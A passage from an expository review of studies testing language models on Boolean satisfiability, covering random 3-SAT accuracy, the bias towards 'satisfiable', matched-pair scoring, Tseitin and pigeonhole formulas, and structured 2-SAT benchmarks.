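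R1's accuracy was nearly perfect on 2-SAT and on Horn formulas, which unit propagation can settle. The other models did worse on 2-SAT near the threshold at density 1 and showed no clear pattern on Horn formulas. These results are less informative than they look because only about 16% of the formulas in each pool are satisfiable, so a model that always answered "unsatisfiable" would be right about 84% of the time. The 2-SAT densities also start at 1, so there are no formulas below the threshold for comparison.

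### R1's search traces

The researchers chose R1 partly because its chain of thought is public. They annotated its traces by hand and compared the steps with known algorithms. R1 looked for clauses with a single literal and for variables that occur with only one sign. It tended to branch on variables that occur often in the shortest clauses, and it followed forced values by unit propagation. After a contradiction, it backtracked to an earlier choice, sometimes skipping several later ones. GPT-4o made greedy choices and never backtracked.

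One annotated failure, short enough to check, involves a formula with 10 variables and 30 clauses, which R1 wrongly concluded was probably unsatisfiable. R1 set x10 to false, x7 to true and x9 to false, then tried setting x5, x4 and x6 to true. This led to a contradiction over x1, and R1 correctly backtracked to x6. But it failed to undo the value of x3, which it had derived from x6. This mistake happened to do no harm, because two other clauses rule out the same values.

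R1 backtracked further, set x5 and x4 to false, and came to the clause (not-x10 or x5 or x4). It wrongly concluded that x5 had to be true, which contradicted the choice it had just made. The clause was already satisfied because x10 was false. This mistake led R1 to abandon a branch that contains a solution: setting x7 to true and all the other variables to false satisfies all 30 clauses. R1 then tried a few other branches and stopped with part of the tree unexplored.

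Hazra and colleagues found both kinds of error elsewhere. R1 often stopped before finishing the search, and it sometimes lost track of its state, for example by considering only 47 of 48 clauses. Its search was also less orderly on menus than on raw clauses, which they take as a sign that its ability depends on familiar formats.

They still conclude that R1 had learned the logic of search and not just its style. As evidence, they cite the traces, the flat accuracy curve, and the fact that R1 wrote more when the input was longer, while the other models' outputs stayed about the same length. They suggest that reinforcement learning made the difference, since R1 did far better than V3, the model DeepSeek trained it from.

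### How far the evidence for search goes

The formulas are small enough to solve without an efficient search. They have 7.2 variables on average, which means about 150 possible assignments, and R1 could write up to 32,000 tokens of reasoning, or about 200 per assignment. Trying the assignments one by one would often have worked, and it would also have produced a flat curve. With 10 variables, R1 would have had about 31 tokens per assignment, so full enumeration would have been difficult. The traces don't look like enumeration, but the scores alone are not enough to rule it out.

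The traces are also limited as evidence of reasoning. Textbooks and web pages describe SAT heuristics at length, so a model could learn to write "let's backtrack" without keeping the record of choices that backtracking needs. R1's mistakes with x3 and x5 are failures to keep that record. The annotation was qualitative, and Es-sebbani and colleagues treat imitation of solvers as only one interpretation of such results. A stricter test would use a program to replay each trace and count how many of the supposedly forced values follow from the clauses.

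The length of R1's reasoning only partly follows the pattern of a solver's effort. It grew with density but stayed high in the over-constrained region, where a solver's effort falls. Hazra and colleagues explain that R1 tried several strategies before it concluded that a formula had no solution. Going through more clauses may also simply take more text.

High scores at high density are weak evidence of reasoning in any of the models. Most formulas at that density are unsatisfiable, and an empty answer means "no solution", so a model that returns one without working through the formula will usually be right. The researchers print a reply that describes a 10-variable formula as too complex to solve by hand and then gives an empty answer.

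None of this explains R1's lead in the hard region. A model cannot infer the answer from density there, and it gets credit for a satisfiable formula only if it provides an assignment that works. R1 must therefore have worked through the clauses to some extent. Larger formulas are needed to test whether it did so systematically enough to scale.

### Twelve models at 75 variables

Zhang, Chen and Chen gave 12 models random 3-SAT formulas with 75 variables, far too many to check every assignment. They generated 320 formulas at each of five densities from 3.5 to 5.5. They asked the models to say whether a formula was satisfiable, give a satisfying assignment if there was one, and report the number of branches and conflicts along the way.

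Most models answered "satisfiable" almost regardless of density, so their accuracy was close to 100% at density 3.5, where nearly all formulas are satisfiable, and close to zero at densities of 5 and above, where nearly all are unsatisfiable. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o1 did much better at high density, though o1 leaned towards answering "unsatisfiable". GPT-5 was the only model whose share of "satisfiable" answers fell steadily as density rose, but it fell later and much more gradually than the actual share of satisfiable formulas.

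The models reported branch counts that did not peak near the threshold, unlike a solver's. This is weak evidence about how they worked, because a model may be unable to count its own steps. Zhang, Chen and Chen excluded the self-reported counts from their later analysis because the counts did not match the solver's search depth.

Hazra and colleagues suggested that language models associate long inputs with unsatisfiability. The 75-variable results are evidence against this for most of the models tested. A model that used length or density in this way would have done very well at density 5.5 by answering "unsatisfiable", but these models answered "satisfiable". GPT-5's gradual curve is harder to interpret, because either a rough estimate of density or a search that often fails could produce it.

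Zhang, Chen and Chen then collected unsatisfiable formulas at densities between 3.5 and 4, where most formulas are satisfiable, to separate the effect of density from that of whether a formula is satisfiable. They collected 70 formulas for each size, from 5 to 140 variables. All the models recognised fewer formulas as unsatisfiable when there were more variables, with sharp drops from 25 variables onwards. The reasoning models GPT-5, o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek's deepseek-reasoner did better than the general-purpose models, some of which failed almost completely on larger formulas. Unsatisfiable formulas are rare at these densities, so they may differ from typical random formulas in other ways.

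### The bias towards "satisfiable"

The same bias appears in other tests. *SATBench*, which turns SAT formulas into 2,100 natural-language puzzles, lists it among the systematic errors of language models. The best model tested there, OpenAI's o4-mini, got 65.0% of the hard unsatisfiable puzzles right, compared with 50% for guessing. On structured 2-SAT formulas, Es-sebbani and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B labeled 88.3% of the unsatisfiable ones satisfiable. They therefore also require a witness, an explicit assignment that a program can check.

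*The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026) offers an explanation based on the reasoning traces of Llama and OLMo models. Llama3-70B was right on 52.6% of the satisfiable formulas in the main comparison and on 15.9% of the unsatisfiable ones. When these models wrongly answered "satisfiable", they had treated the task as a search for a solution rather than a proof that none exists, spending more of the trace checking assignments and repeating themselves and less of it looking for a contradiction.

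A classifier that used only such features of the trace, and not the final answer, could tell these failures apart fairly well. It scored 0.80 for Llama3-70B and 0.91 for OLMo2-13B, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When given only the sentences just before the answer, it scored about 0.57 for both. The pattern can therefore help explain a failure afterwards, but it is not much use for predicting one.

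A model that checks carelessly will also tend to err towards "satisfiable", because overlooking a single clause can make an invalid assignment look like a solution, whereas proving that no solution exists requires ruling out every branch.

### Matched pairs and the Accurate Differentiation Rate

Zhang, Chen and Chen designed their matched pairs to counter both the density cue and this bias. They start from an unsatisfiable formula and try three kinds of edit in turn: flipping the sign of one literal, replacing a literal with another variable, and deleting a clause. They stop as soon as MiniSat finds a solution to the edited formula. The densities of the two formulas in a pair differ by at most 1/n, where n is the number of variables.

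Flipping one sign is enough to make the unsatisfiable set of eight clauses on p, q and r satisfiable. If (p or q or r) becomes (not-p or q or r), no clause excludes the assignment in which all three variables are false, and that assignment is the formula's only solution.

The Accurate Differentiation Rate, or ADR, is the share of pairs for which a model gets both formulas right. If r_S is its accuracy on the satisfiable formulas and r_U its accuracy on the unsatisfiable ones, then

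max(0, r_S + r_U − 1) ≤ ADR ≤ min(r_S, r_U).

Suppose a model is tested on 70 pairs and gets 63 of the satisfiable formulas and 35 of the unsatisfiable ones right. Its accuracy is 98/140, or 0.70. Its ADR is at most 35/70, or 0.50. If all seven of its mistakes on satisfiable formulas fall in pairs whose unsatisfiable formula it got right, it gets both formulas right in 28 pairs, and its ADR is 0.40. If success on one formula in a pair is independent of success on the other, the expected ADR is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

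ADR needs a baseline as much as accuracy does. The table gives the expected scores for four ways of answering without reading the clauses.

| Way of answering | r_S | r_U | Accuracy | ADR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "satisfiable" | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A fair coin for each formula | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| "Satisfiable" with probability 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| One fair coin per pair, same answer for both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

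With 25 or more variables, every model except GPT-5 had an accuracy close to 0.5, and most of the general-purpose models had an ADR below 0.2. An ADR below 0.25 is worse than coin-flipping, so weak reasoning alone cannot explain it, although Zhang, Chen and Chen interpret these low scores as a collapse of reasoning. A model can score this low because it favours one answer or, as in the last row, because it gives the same answer to two formulas that look alike. It would do the latter if it estimated satisfiability from density. Publishing r_S and r_U next to the ADR would show which explanation applies.

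GPT-5 had an ADR of 0.79 at 25 variables, far above any guessing strategy in the table. A problem of that size has about 34 million possible assignments, too many to write out. This result is better evidence of real search than anything in the 10-variable tests.

At 50 variables, GPT-5's ADR was 0.35, but only about a fifth of the runs finished before the time limit. If that means 14 of 70 pairs, GPT-5 got about five right, and coin-flipping would do at least as well about a quarter of the time. The runs that finished may also have been the easier ones. The result shows that GPT-5 reached a limit somewhere between 25 and 50 variables, but it is only weak evidence of how well GPT-5 reasons when it has enough time.

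On pairs of 2-SAT formulas, GPT-5 kept a high ADR up to 50 variables, the largest size tested. Deepseek-reasoner became unstable at 25 variables, and Claude Opus 4 failed on nearly all pairs with more than 10 variables. The contrast with 3-SAT fits the theory, since 2-SAT needs no deeply nested assumptions, but a large difference in input length confounds the comparison. At the two thresholds, a formula with 50 variables has about 50 clauses in 2-SAT and about 213 in 3-SAT.

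### Whether a high ADR rules out shortcuts

Matched pairs largely remove density as a cue, but a model can still get a high ADR without proving that any formula is unsatisfiable. It could look for a solution for a while and answer "unsatisfiable" if it doesn't find one. If it finds a solution for 79% of the satisfiable formulas and never accepts a false one, its ADR will be 0.79. This strategy requires reasoning about the clauses, but it is not a complete search, and it will fail when solutions become harder to find.

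The editing procedure could also introduce cues to the answer. Every pair starts from an unsatisfiable formula, so anything unusual created by an edit appears only in the satisfiable one. In the example with p, q and r, the flipped clause duplicates another clause, and a model could learn that a repeated clause means "satisfiable". Such duplicates are unlikely in larger formulas, and none of the models was trained on these pairs. A generator could remove the cue by starting half of the pairs from a satisfiable formula.

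Checking witnesses guards against lucky guesses on the satisfiable half, and Zhang, Chen and Chen report that models with a higher ADR also gave more valid assignments. The unsatisfiable half has no witnesses to check, so a model would have to write out a refutation, such as a list of branches with the clause that fails at the end of each. For the eight clauses on p, q and r, four branches would be enough.

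Pairs also do not show why one formula is harder for a model than another. *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (2026) points out that density and search effort change together in random formulas. Separating the two requires formulas with a designed structure.

### The same formulas as graphs and boxes

A model that reasons about the constraints should give the same answer when the constraints are written in another form. Zhang, Chen and Chen tested this by converting their pairs into two other problems.

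Vertex cover is the problem of deciding whether k nodes of a network can touch every connection. The textbook conversion from 3-SAT creates two connected nodes for each variable, one for true and one for false. Each clause becomes a triangle, with each corner connected to the node for one of the clause's three literals. With n variables and m clauses, a cover of n + 2m nodes exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable. A formula with 25 variables and 100 clauses becomes a network of 350 nodes and 625 connections.

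The models gave the same verdict on the formula and the network in 75.3% of cases. When the verdicts differed, the formula verdict was right 73% of the time. GPT-5's ADR at 25 variables fell from 0.79 on formulas to about 0.27 on networks, close to what coin-flipping would score.

The other conversion turns each formula into a puzzle about placing objects in a three-dimensional grid. The verdicts on the formula and the puzzle agreed in 80.2% of cases, and when they differed, each was about equally likely to be right. The reasoning models again had a higher ADR on the original formulas.

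Zhang, Chen and Chen take the agreement as evidence of stable decision rules across representations, but it is weak evidence for reasoning because bias also produces agreement. A model that answers "yes" 85% of the time, independently of the problem, will give the same answer to two representations of a problem about 75% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²). The drop in GPT-5's ADR is more informative, because it shows that the ability to solve a 25-variable formula did not carry over to a longer version of the same problem. The test does not separate the effect of the unfamiliar form from that of the extra length.

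### Newer models

There appear to be no published random 3-SAT scores for the strongest models of late 2026 working without a solver or code. The closest results come from broader sets of puzzles and from models released earlier in 2026 or in previous years.

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and four other models on nine kinds of puzzle, including SAT. Accuracy was high on easy instances and often fell abruptly beyond a certain difficulty. They argue that real reasoning should get worse gradually, so abrupt failure points to heuristics. This inference is doubtful for SAT. If each extra variable adds 10% to the work, 25 more variables multiply it by about 11, and a model that searches correctly will run out of tokens or time within a fairly narrow range of sizes. GPT-5's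 many timeouts at 50 variables fit this explanation.

*MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 329 constraint problems, such as constructing Latin squares or networks without triangles. Each model had to produce a valid solution or state correctly that none exists. The set includes only problems that at least one leading model had failed, so the scores are lower than they would be on an unfiltered set. Without tools, GPT-5.5 solved 66.9% of the problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro 51.7% and Claude Opus 4.7 42.6%.

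About 69% of the problems have a solution, so a model that always answered "yes" would get about 69% of the yes-or-no verdicts right. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran without extended thinking, got 72.0% of the verdicts right but solved only 18.5% of the problems. On the problems without a solution, it was right 16.8% of the time. GPT-5.5 got 79.0% of the verdicts right, and it also solved a smaller share of the problems than that, though the gap was much smaller.

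## Formulas built to separate surface features from proof difficulty

Density and search effort change together in random 3-SAT. The matched pairs of Zhang, Chen and Chen do not separate them, because the pairs do not control the effort needed to refute the unsatisfiable formula. A test that separates them needs unsatisfiable formulas that look alike but differ greatly in the length of their shortest proofs. In *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (July 2026), Verma built such a test from formulas that logicians had long used as hard cases for automatic provers.

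### Resolution proofs and Tseitin formulas

Resolution is a proof system with one rule. The rule takes two clauses that contain the same variable with opposite signs and derives a clause made of all their other literals. For example, (x or z) and (y or not-z) give (x or y). A formula is unsatisfiable exactly when applying this rule repeatedly can produce the empty clause, which no assignment can satisfy. The length of a proof is the number of clauses in it.

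As with Davis-Putnam solvers, proof length limits the speed of solvers that learn a clause from each contradiction, because resolution can derive every clause they learn. Chew, de Colnet and colleagues (2024) add in *Hardness of Random Reordered Encodings of Parity for Resolution and CDCL* that, conversely, a solver that made the right choices could follow any given resolution proof.

Tseitin formulas turn a graph into a contradiction about odd and even numbers. Take a triangle with nodes A, B and C, and let x, y and z be the edges AB, BC and CA. Each edge is a variable. Each node has a required parity, which is 1 if an odd number of its edges must be true and 0 if an even number must be. Let A have parity 1 and the other two parity 0:

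- A: exactly one of x and z is true, or (x or z), (not-x or not-z)
- B: x and y have the same value, or (not-x or y), (x or not-y)
- C: y and z have the same value, or (not-y or z), (y or not-z)

Adding up the true edges at all three nodes counts each true edge twice, so the total must be even. But the required parities add up to 1, so the six clauses contradict each other. The same argument works for any connected graph, and the formula is unsatisfiable exactly when the required parities have an odd sum.

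Resolution refutes the triangle in five steps:

1. (x or z) and (y or not-z) give (x or y).
2. (x or y) and (x or not-y) give (x).
3. (not-x or y) and (not-y or z) give (not-x or z).
4. (not-x or z) and (not-x or not-z) give (not-x).
5. (x) and (not-x) give the empty clause.

Deriving the contradiction is quicker with arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. The constraints become the equations x + z = 1, x + y = 0 and y + z = 0. Adding the first two gives y + z = 1, and adding the third gives 0 = 1. For a graph with V nodes, this takes V − 1 additions, whatever the graph's shape.

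### Expanders and ladders

The shape of the graph greatly affects how hard the formula is for resolution. Hirsch (2026) gives a short proof in *Boolean Satisfiability Lecture 7*. Each clause in a resolution proof has a count, which is the smallest number of nodes whose constraints together imply it. The original clauses have a count of 1. The empty clause has a count of V, the number of nodes, because dropping any node makes the remaining constraints consistent. A resolution step combines two clauses, and the result's count is at most the sum of theirs. The count therefore cannot jump from below V/3 to above 2V/3, so some clause in the proof must have a count between V/3 and 2V/3.

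That clause depends on a group of between a third and two thirds of the nodes. The clause must contain every edge that connects this group to the rest of the graph. If such an edge were missing, we could flip its value to satisfy the constraint at its node in the group without affecting the group's other constraints or the clause. The clause would then follow from those other constraints alone, so a smaller group would have been enough.

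An expander is a graph in which every medium-sized group of nodes has many edges leaving it, in proportion to the number of nodes. Any resolution proof for a formula built from an expander therefore contains a very long clause. By a general theorem, any short proof can be rewritten so that all its clauses are fairly short. The formula has no such proof, so its shortest proof must be exponentially long.

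A ladder has two rails connected by rungs. If we cut it between two rungs, only two edges connect the left part to the right. A proof can work from left to right and track only the combined parity of those two edges, so its length grows in proportion to the number of rungs. Treewidth measures how far a graph is from being a tree, and is 1 for a tree and 2 for a ladder. *Characterizing Tseitin-formulas with short regular resolution refutations* (2021) proves that, for families of graphs with a limited number of edges per node, a restricted form of resolution has proofs of polynomial length exactly when treewidth grows no faster than the logarithm of the graph's size.

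Verma used random graphs with three edges per node, which are expanders with high probability. Each node contributes four clauses of three literals. A 40-node graph gives 60 variables and 160 clauses, a density of 2.67 clauses per variable. A 40-node ladder gives 58 variables and 152 clauses, a density of 2.62, because its four corner nodes have two edges. The table shows the median conflict count of the solver Glucose on ten formulas per cell, with random unsatisfiable formulas of density 6 for comparison.

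| Approximate number of variables | 12 | 24 | 36 | 48 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expander | 28.5 | 113 | 550 | 2,551 | 5,550 |
| Ladder | 8 | 33 | 59 | 84 | 117 |
| Random, density 6 | 6.5 | 11 | 16.5 | 25.5 | 43.5 |

At 36 variables and above, five other solvers also had far more conflicts on the expanders. The random formulas are more than twice as dense as the expanders but are the easiest of the three to refute.

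### Three models on the same formulas

Verma gave three general-purpose models 243 formulas each, 60 from each of four families plus three pigeonhole formulas. The models received the clauses as lists of integers and had to answer only "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable". If solver effort predicted failure, accuracy would be clearly higher on ladders than on expanders. The table gives accuracy in percent, counting a missing verdict as an error.

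| Formulas | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, satisfiable | 92 | 100 | 38 |
| Expander | 18 | 53 | 30 |
| Ladder | 38 | 22 | 47 |
| Random, unsatisfiable | 27 | 0 | 2 |
| Ladder minus expander, in points | +20 | −32 | +17 |

When the three models are combined, the differences mostly cancel, leaving +1.7 points. Across all the unsatisfiable formulas, the correlation between a correct answer and the conflict count was slightly positive (0.15), but the hypothesis predicts a negative one. Density did not predict accuracy either. A model that treated high density as a sign of unsatisfiability would have done best on the dense random formulas, but these models did their worst, or nearly their worst, on them.

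The result is good evidence that solver difficulty does not simply carry over to these models, but weaker evidence about how they reason. Every Tseitin formula in the test is unsatisfiable, so a model's accuracy on them is the rate at which it answers "unsatisfiable". Llama 4 got every satisfiable random formula right and every unsatisfiable one wrong, so its answers did not distinguish between the two. Its 53% accuracy on expanders could come from anything in the text that makes it answer "unsatisfiable" more often.

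The ladder's shape is also visible in the text, because its corner nodes produce eight two-literal clauses, about a fifth of the total at the sizes tested, while the expanders have none. Small formulas also match less closely in size. With 8 nodes, an expander has 32 clauses and a ladder has 24.

The formulas given to the models had only 12 to 30 variables, because accuracy approaches a floor on larger ones. At 24 variables, Glucose needed about 3.4 times as many conflicts for the median expander as for the median ladder, compared with 47 times as many at 60 variables. A modest effect of proof length could therefore easily have gone unnoticed. An earlier workshop paper by Jiang and Cai (2026), *Beyond Clause Count*, did find that Tseitin families with equal numbers of clauses differed substantially in difficulty for language models. According to Verma, though, those families also differed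 in number of variables, input length and clause length.

The comparison would be cleaner if every formula had a satisfiable twin, made by changing the required parity of one node. In the triangle, for example, giving B parity 1 changes its clauses to (x or y) and (not-x or not-y), and setting only x to true then satisfies the whole formula. The twin has the same number of clauses of each length, and each variable still appears negated as often as unnegated. The formulas could then be scored by ADR.

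The second is to replace the ladders with formulas that Chew and colleagues studied. Each formula combines two constraints, that the sum of n variables is even and that it is odd. Both constraints add the variables one at a time and store the running parity in helper variables. If they use the same order, there is a short resolution proof. If the second uses a random order, the shortest resolution proof is exponentially long with high probability. For n = 22, both versions have 60 variables and 160 clauses of three literals each, and they differ only in how the variables are grouped.

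### Renaming the pigeonhole formulas

The pigeonhole formulas encode the claim that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with no two sharing. Each pair of a pigeon and a hole has one variable. With four pigeons and three holes, there are 12 variables and 22 clauses. Four clauses require each pigeon to have a hole, and the other 18 prevent any two pigeons from sharing one.

Haken proved in 1985 that resolution needs exponentially long proofs for pigeonhole formulas. *Generalizing Boolean Satisfiability I* (2011) attributes this to the counting involved. To show that n + 1 pigeons do not fit into n holes, a proof has to show that n pigeons do not fit into n − 1 holes, and so on down, which is awkward to express in clauses. The SAT solver Glucose encountered 7 conflicts with three holes and 7,100 with seven. Someone who recognises the problem can answer at once, because there are more pigeons than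 holes.

Verma made 15 altered versions of each of the five formulas with three to seven holes by renaming the variables and shuffling the clauses and literals. These changes preserve the answer and the length of the shortest proof. Llama 3.3 answered "unsatisfiable" for all five originals but for only 5 of the 75 altered versions (6.7%). Llama 4 got none of the originals and 6.7% of the altered versions right.

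Llama 3.3 evidently relied on the standard numbering or order, since a model that counted pigeons or worked through the clauses would not drop to 7%. The test changed both together, so their effects cannot be separated. The model may have recognised a textbook example. In another test, it wrongly answered "unsatisfiable" for 9 of 48 satisfiable formulas that resembled pigeonhole problems, compared with 1 of 48 random formulas of the same size and density. The resemblance seems to make this answer more likely but does not reliably trigger it.

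### Tokens spent on hard and easy proofs

Verma also compared how many tokens the models wrote, because a model might work harder on a difficult proof and still get the verdict wrong. Llama 3.3 wrote a median of 555 tokens for expanders and 557 for ladders. Llama 4 wrote somewhat fewer for expanders (about 1,220 against 1,390), and Mistral showed no clear difference. An expander formula with 18 variables has 48 clauses, and copying them out would take nearly 555 tokens. That leaves little room for search, so there may have been no search effort for the token counts to measure.

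The results for the reasoning model Nemotron 3 Ultra are more informative. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, it wrote a median of 8,385 tokens for expanders and 9,998 for ladders, the opposite of what proof length predicts. With twice the limit and larger formulas, it wrote more for expanders (19,976) than for ladders (17,889), but the difference could be due to chance. These medians exclude the longest attempts, those that reached the limit, which could hide a real difference.

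Nemotron spent the most on the random unsatisfiable formulas, which are the easiest for Glucose. All 28 runs that produced a verdict there reached the lower limit, and accuracy was 3.6%, compared with 100% on satisfiable random formulas. Nemotron may have kept looking for a solution that did not exist, like the Llama and OLMo models whose traces showed a search for assignments instead of contradictions.

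The main accuracy comparison includes no reasoning models. Verma excluded gpt-oss-120b because it gave no usable verdict on 189 of the 243 formulas. The same model never ran out of tokens on the 2-SAT problems of Es-sebbani and colleagues, who allowed it 32,768. Those problems are easier, but it is still unclear whether the missing verdicts came from a lack of ability or from the test conditions.

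### Searching differently from a solver

Even a perfect version of this experiment would test only whether a model has difficulty with the same formulas as a resolution-based solver. A model may search differently from Glucose, or reason in a way that makes search unnecessary. For example, it could add the parity equations, a method known as Gaussian elimination that some practical solvers use. This takes V − 1 steps for both an expander and a ladder, so a model that did this would show no gap between them.

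A zero gap would suggest such a method if accuracy were also close to 100% on both kinds of formula and on their satisfiable twins. But the three models in Verma's comparison were wrong on most unsatisfiable formulas of nearly every kind, which suggests that they rarely completed a valid refutation by any method. Models showed the same weakness in *SATBench*, averaging 67.3% on hard satisfiable puzzles and 39.3% on hard unsatisfiable ones.

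Newer models can write full refutations of some of these formulas. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) required models to write a proof for each of 300 problems. The set includes 60 Tseitin problems and 30 pigeonhole problems in which each pigeon stops at a resting place on the way to its hole. Each step must follow from at most five earlier statements, and a SAT solver checks that it does. Models therefore can't succeed by guessing or by favouring one verdict. After small syntax errors were repaired automatically, Gemini 3.1 Pro proved 72% of the problems, GPT-5.2 53%, Claude Opus 4.5 44% and GPT-4o 1%.

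The leading models did well on chains of implications and on graph colouring, and worse on the Tseitin and pigeonhole problems. Some of the easier families have longer problems, so length does not explain the difference. Arkoudas and Batzoglou argue that models, like resolution, have trouble with contradictions that appear only when many constraints are combined, as in parity and counting. That fits their results, but their families differ in many ways besides proof length. They also chose problems with resolution proofs of fewer than 300 steps, so they did not test exponentially long proofs.

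In more than a dozen of the 70 colouring problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised that the clauses described a graph, an approach not available to a standard solver. In one of them, it found four nodes that were all connected to each other and argued that three colours could not be enough. Arkoudas and Batzoglou count this as reasoning because the model has to reconstruct the graph from clauses with meaningless variable names. Unlike recognising a familiar numbering, this approach yields a proof that can be checked.

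Many of the failed proofs contained elementary errors. GPT-5.2, for example, derived A15 from (A16 or A15). The researchers took one such step from each logically flawed proof by nine leading models and asked the model that had written it whether the step was valid. The models rejected every one. They could judge the steps individually but did not do so reliably during a long derivation, so a proof with many steps can fail even when each step is easy for the model.

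### 2-SAT formulas with adjustable structure

Es-sebbani and colleagues chose 2-SAT because solving it takes little search, so they attribute failures to reasoning rather than to the amount of search required. Their formulas rely on the implication graph, which has a node for each literal and an arrow for each of the two implications in a clause. A 2-SAT formula is unsatisfiable when this graph has a path from some x to not-x and back.

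Their simplest generator builds such a cycle directly:

a → b → c → not-a → d → e → a

If a is true, three steps lead to not-a, and if a is false, three more lead back to a. The formula has five variables and one clause per step. The experimenter can lengthen the cycle, or move not-a along it, making one half longer and the other shorter.

Three other generators produce formulas that always have a solution:

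- **Free variables.** Some variables can take any value, and each of the others must equal one of them or its negation. With f free variables there are 2^f solutions.
- **Planted backbone.** Pairs of clauses such as (x or a) and (x or not-a) force chosen variables to have fixed values. The remaining clauses contain only un-negated literals or only negated ones.
- **Late bridge.** One set of variables occurs in clauses such as (p or q), and another in clauses such as (not-r or not-s). Making the first set true and the second false satisfies everything except one extra clause, such as (not-p or r), which connects the two sets. The experimenter can put this clause anywhere in the list.

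A fifth generator repeats a formula with new variable names.

Es-sebbani and colleagues tested seven openly available models on ten formulas of each size, with each formula worded six ways. The table gives the percentage of contradiction cycles that four of the models correctly called unsatisfiable.

| Clauses | Llama 3.3 70B | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-Next 80B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
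| 5 | 0.0 | 95.0 | 91.7 | 100.0 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 75.0 | 95.0 | 98.3 |
| 20 | 18.3 | 15.0 | 93.3 | 96.7 |
| 50 | 11.7 | 0.0 | 56.7 | 81.7 |
| 100 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 40.0 | 76.7 |

The models scored low for different reasons. Llama 3.3 had the strong bias towards "satisfiable" described earlier, even on formulas with only five clauses. Phi-4-reasoning-plus called only 20.2% of the cycles satisfiable, so most of its failures were answers that were cut off or unreadable. It ran out of space in 30.5% of all its runs. GPT-OSS-120B never ran out of space, and nearly all its errors were wrong "satisfiable" verdicts.

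Accuracy also fell faster than it would if the model made independent mistakes at a constant rate per clause. GPT-OSS-120B followed 20-clause cycles correctly 93.3% of the time. At the same error rate, it would score about 84% on 50-clause cycles, but it scored 56.7%. With only ten formulas at each size, this is suggestive at best. More clauses also mean more text and more variables, so the table alone cannot separate the effect of depth from that of length.

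Moving not-a along the cycle comes closer to separating surface features from proof difficulty, because it changes the longest single path without changing the number of clauses. It had a significant effect at 75 clauses, where the researchers report that evenly split cycles were harder, but no consistent effect across sizes. This may be because a model that follows both halves has to take one step per clause wherever the split is, so the total number of steps stays the same.

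### Correct verdicts without valid solutions

For each satisfiable formula, the models also had to give an assignment that makes it true. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts, followed by the percentage of valid assignments.

| Formulas | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3-Next 80B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free variables, 10 clauses | 100.0 / 1.7 | 100.0 / 91.7 | 100.0 / 83.3 |
| Free variables, 50 clauses | 93.3 / 0.0 | 98.3 / 8.3 | 100.0 / 8.3 |
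| Planted backbone, 100 clauses | 100.0 / 50.0 | 98.3 / 73.3 | 100.0 / 83.3 |
| Late bridge, 100 clauses | 100.0 / 1.7 | 91.7 / 23.3 | 100.0 / 53.3 |

Llama 3.3's verdicts were nearly all correct, but its habit of answering "satisfiable" is enough to explain this, since every formula here has a solution.

The low scores on free variables are surprising because these formulas have almost no depth. Each dependent variable takes its value directly from a free one, so it needs only one step once the free variables have values. But a formula with 50 clauses has 25 dependent variables, and a single mistake makes the assignment invalid. A model that got each dependent variable right 90% of the time would produce a valid assignment only about 7% of the time. Failure on a long formula therefore does not necessarily show that a model has trouble with deep inference.

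### Order, filler and repetition

Clause order affected accuracy in every family, but not always in the same direction. Shuffling helped with the free-variable formulas, and Es-sebbani and colleagues suggest this is because placing related clauses next to each other had led models to commit too early to a wrong structure. The position of the bridge clause made no significant difference, perhaps because models often restated the problem as an unordered list before solving it. The balance between the two sets mattered more. Problems were hardest when the sets were about equal in size, and easier when one was much larger and a model could get far by giving most variables the same value.

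Filler clauses use new variables and do not affect the answer. Adding them to a core of fixed size significantly reduced accuracy in the three satisfiable families, although the core required no extra inference. For free variables, however, 20 core clauses with 30 filler clauses were easier than 50 core clauses, so both the length of the text and its structure matter. Accuracy on the contradiction cycles did not change significantly, but the researchers compared only 75 and 100 clauses, a range in which accuracy had already levelled off.

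A 50-clause backbone formula followed by a copy with new names was about as hard for the models as 100 different clauses. They could have solved the first half and copied the values, but the traces indicate that they rarely detected the repetition. Rewriting the clauses as short detective, spy or heist stories lowered accuracy by about 25 points compared with fixed sentence templates. The stories keep the same implication graph, so the extra difficulty comes from extracting the clauses from the text.

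## Chains and graphs with a known number of steps

To solve a 2-SAT formula, a model has to follow implications from one literal to the next, read negations correctly and, if it must provide a witness, assign every variable a value. In a reachability problem, it only has to follow edges in a graph to decide whether a path leads from a start node to a goal node. The chain from x1 to x9 is a reachability problem with nine nodes and eight edges.

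The standard method for testing reachability is breadth-first search. It lists every node one edge away from the start, then every new node one edge further out, and so on until it finds the goal or runs out of new nodes. Its running time is proportional to the size of the graph, so a computer can easily test reachability at any depth. An experimenter can also set the depth exactly.

### Distance and lookahead

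The obvious measure of depth is distance, the number of edges on the shortest path from start to goal. But distance can overstate the work if a model only has to name the next node on the path. On an unbranched chain, only one edge leaves the start node, so it must lead to the next node, however far away the goal is. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), which trained small transformers to name the next node, therefore introduced lookahead, the number of rounds of breadth-first search needed to determine the right next step. An unbranched chain of any length has a lookahead of 1.

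Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, give an example with five one-way edges:

- 2 → 3
- 4 → 1
- 3 → 6
- 5 → 4
- 5 → 3

To get from 5 to 6, a model has to choose between 4 and 3. The first round of search reaches both, and neither is the goal. The second round goes from 4 to 1 and from 3 to 6, so the right next step is 3. The lookahead and the distance are both 2.

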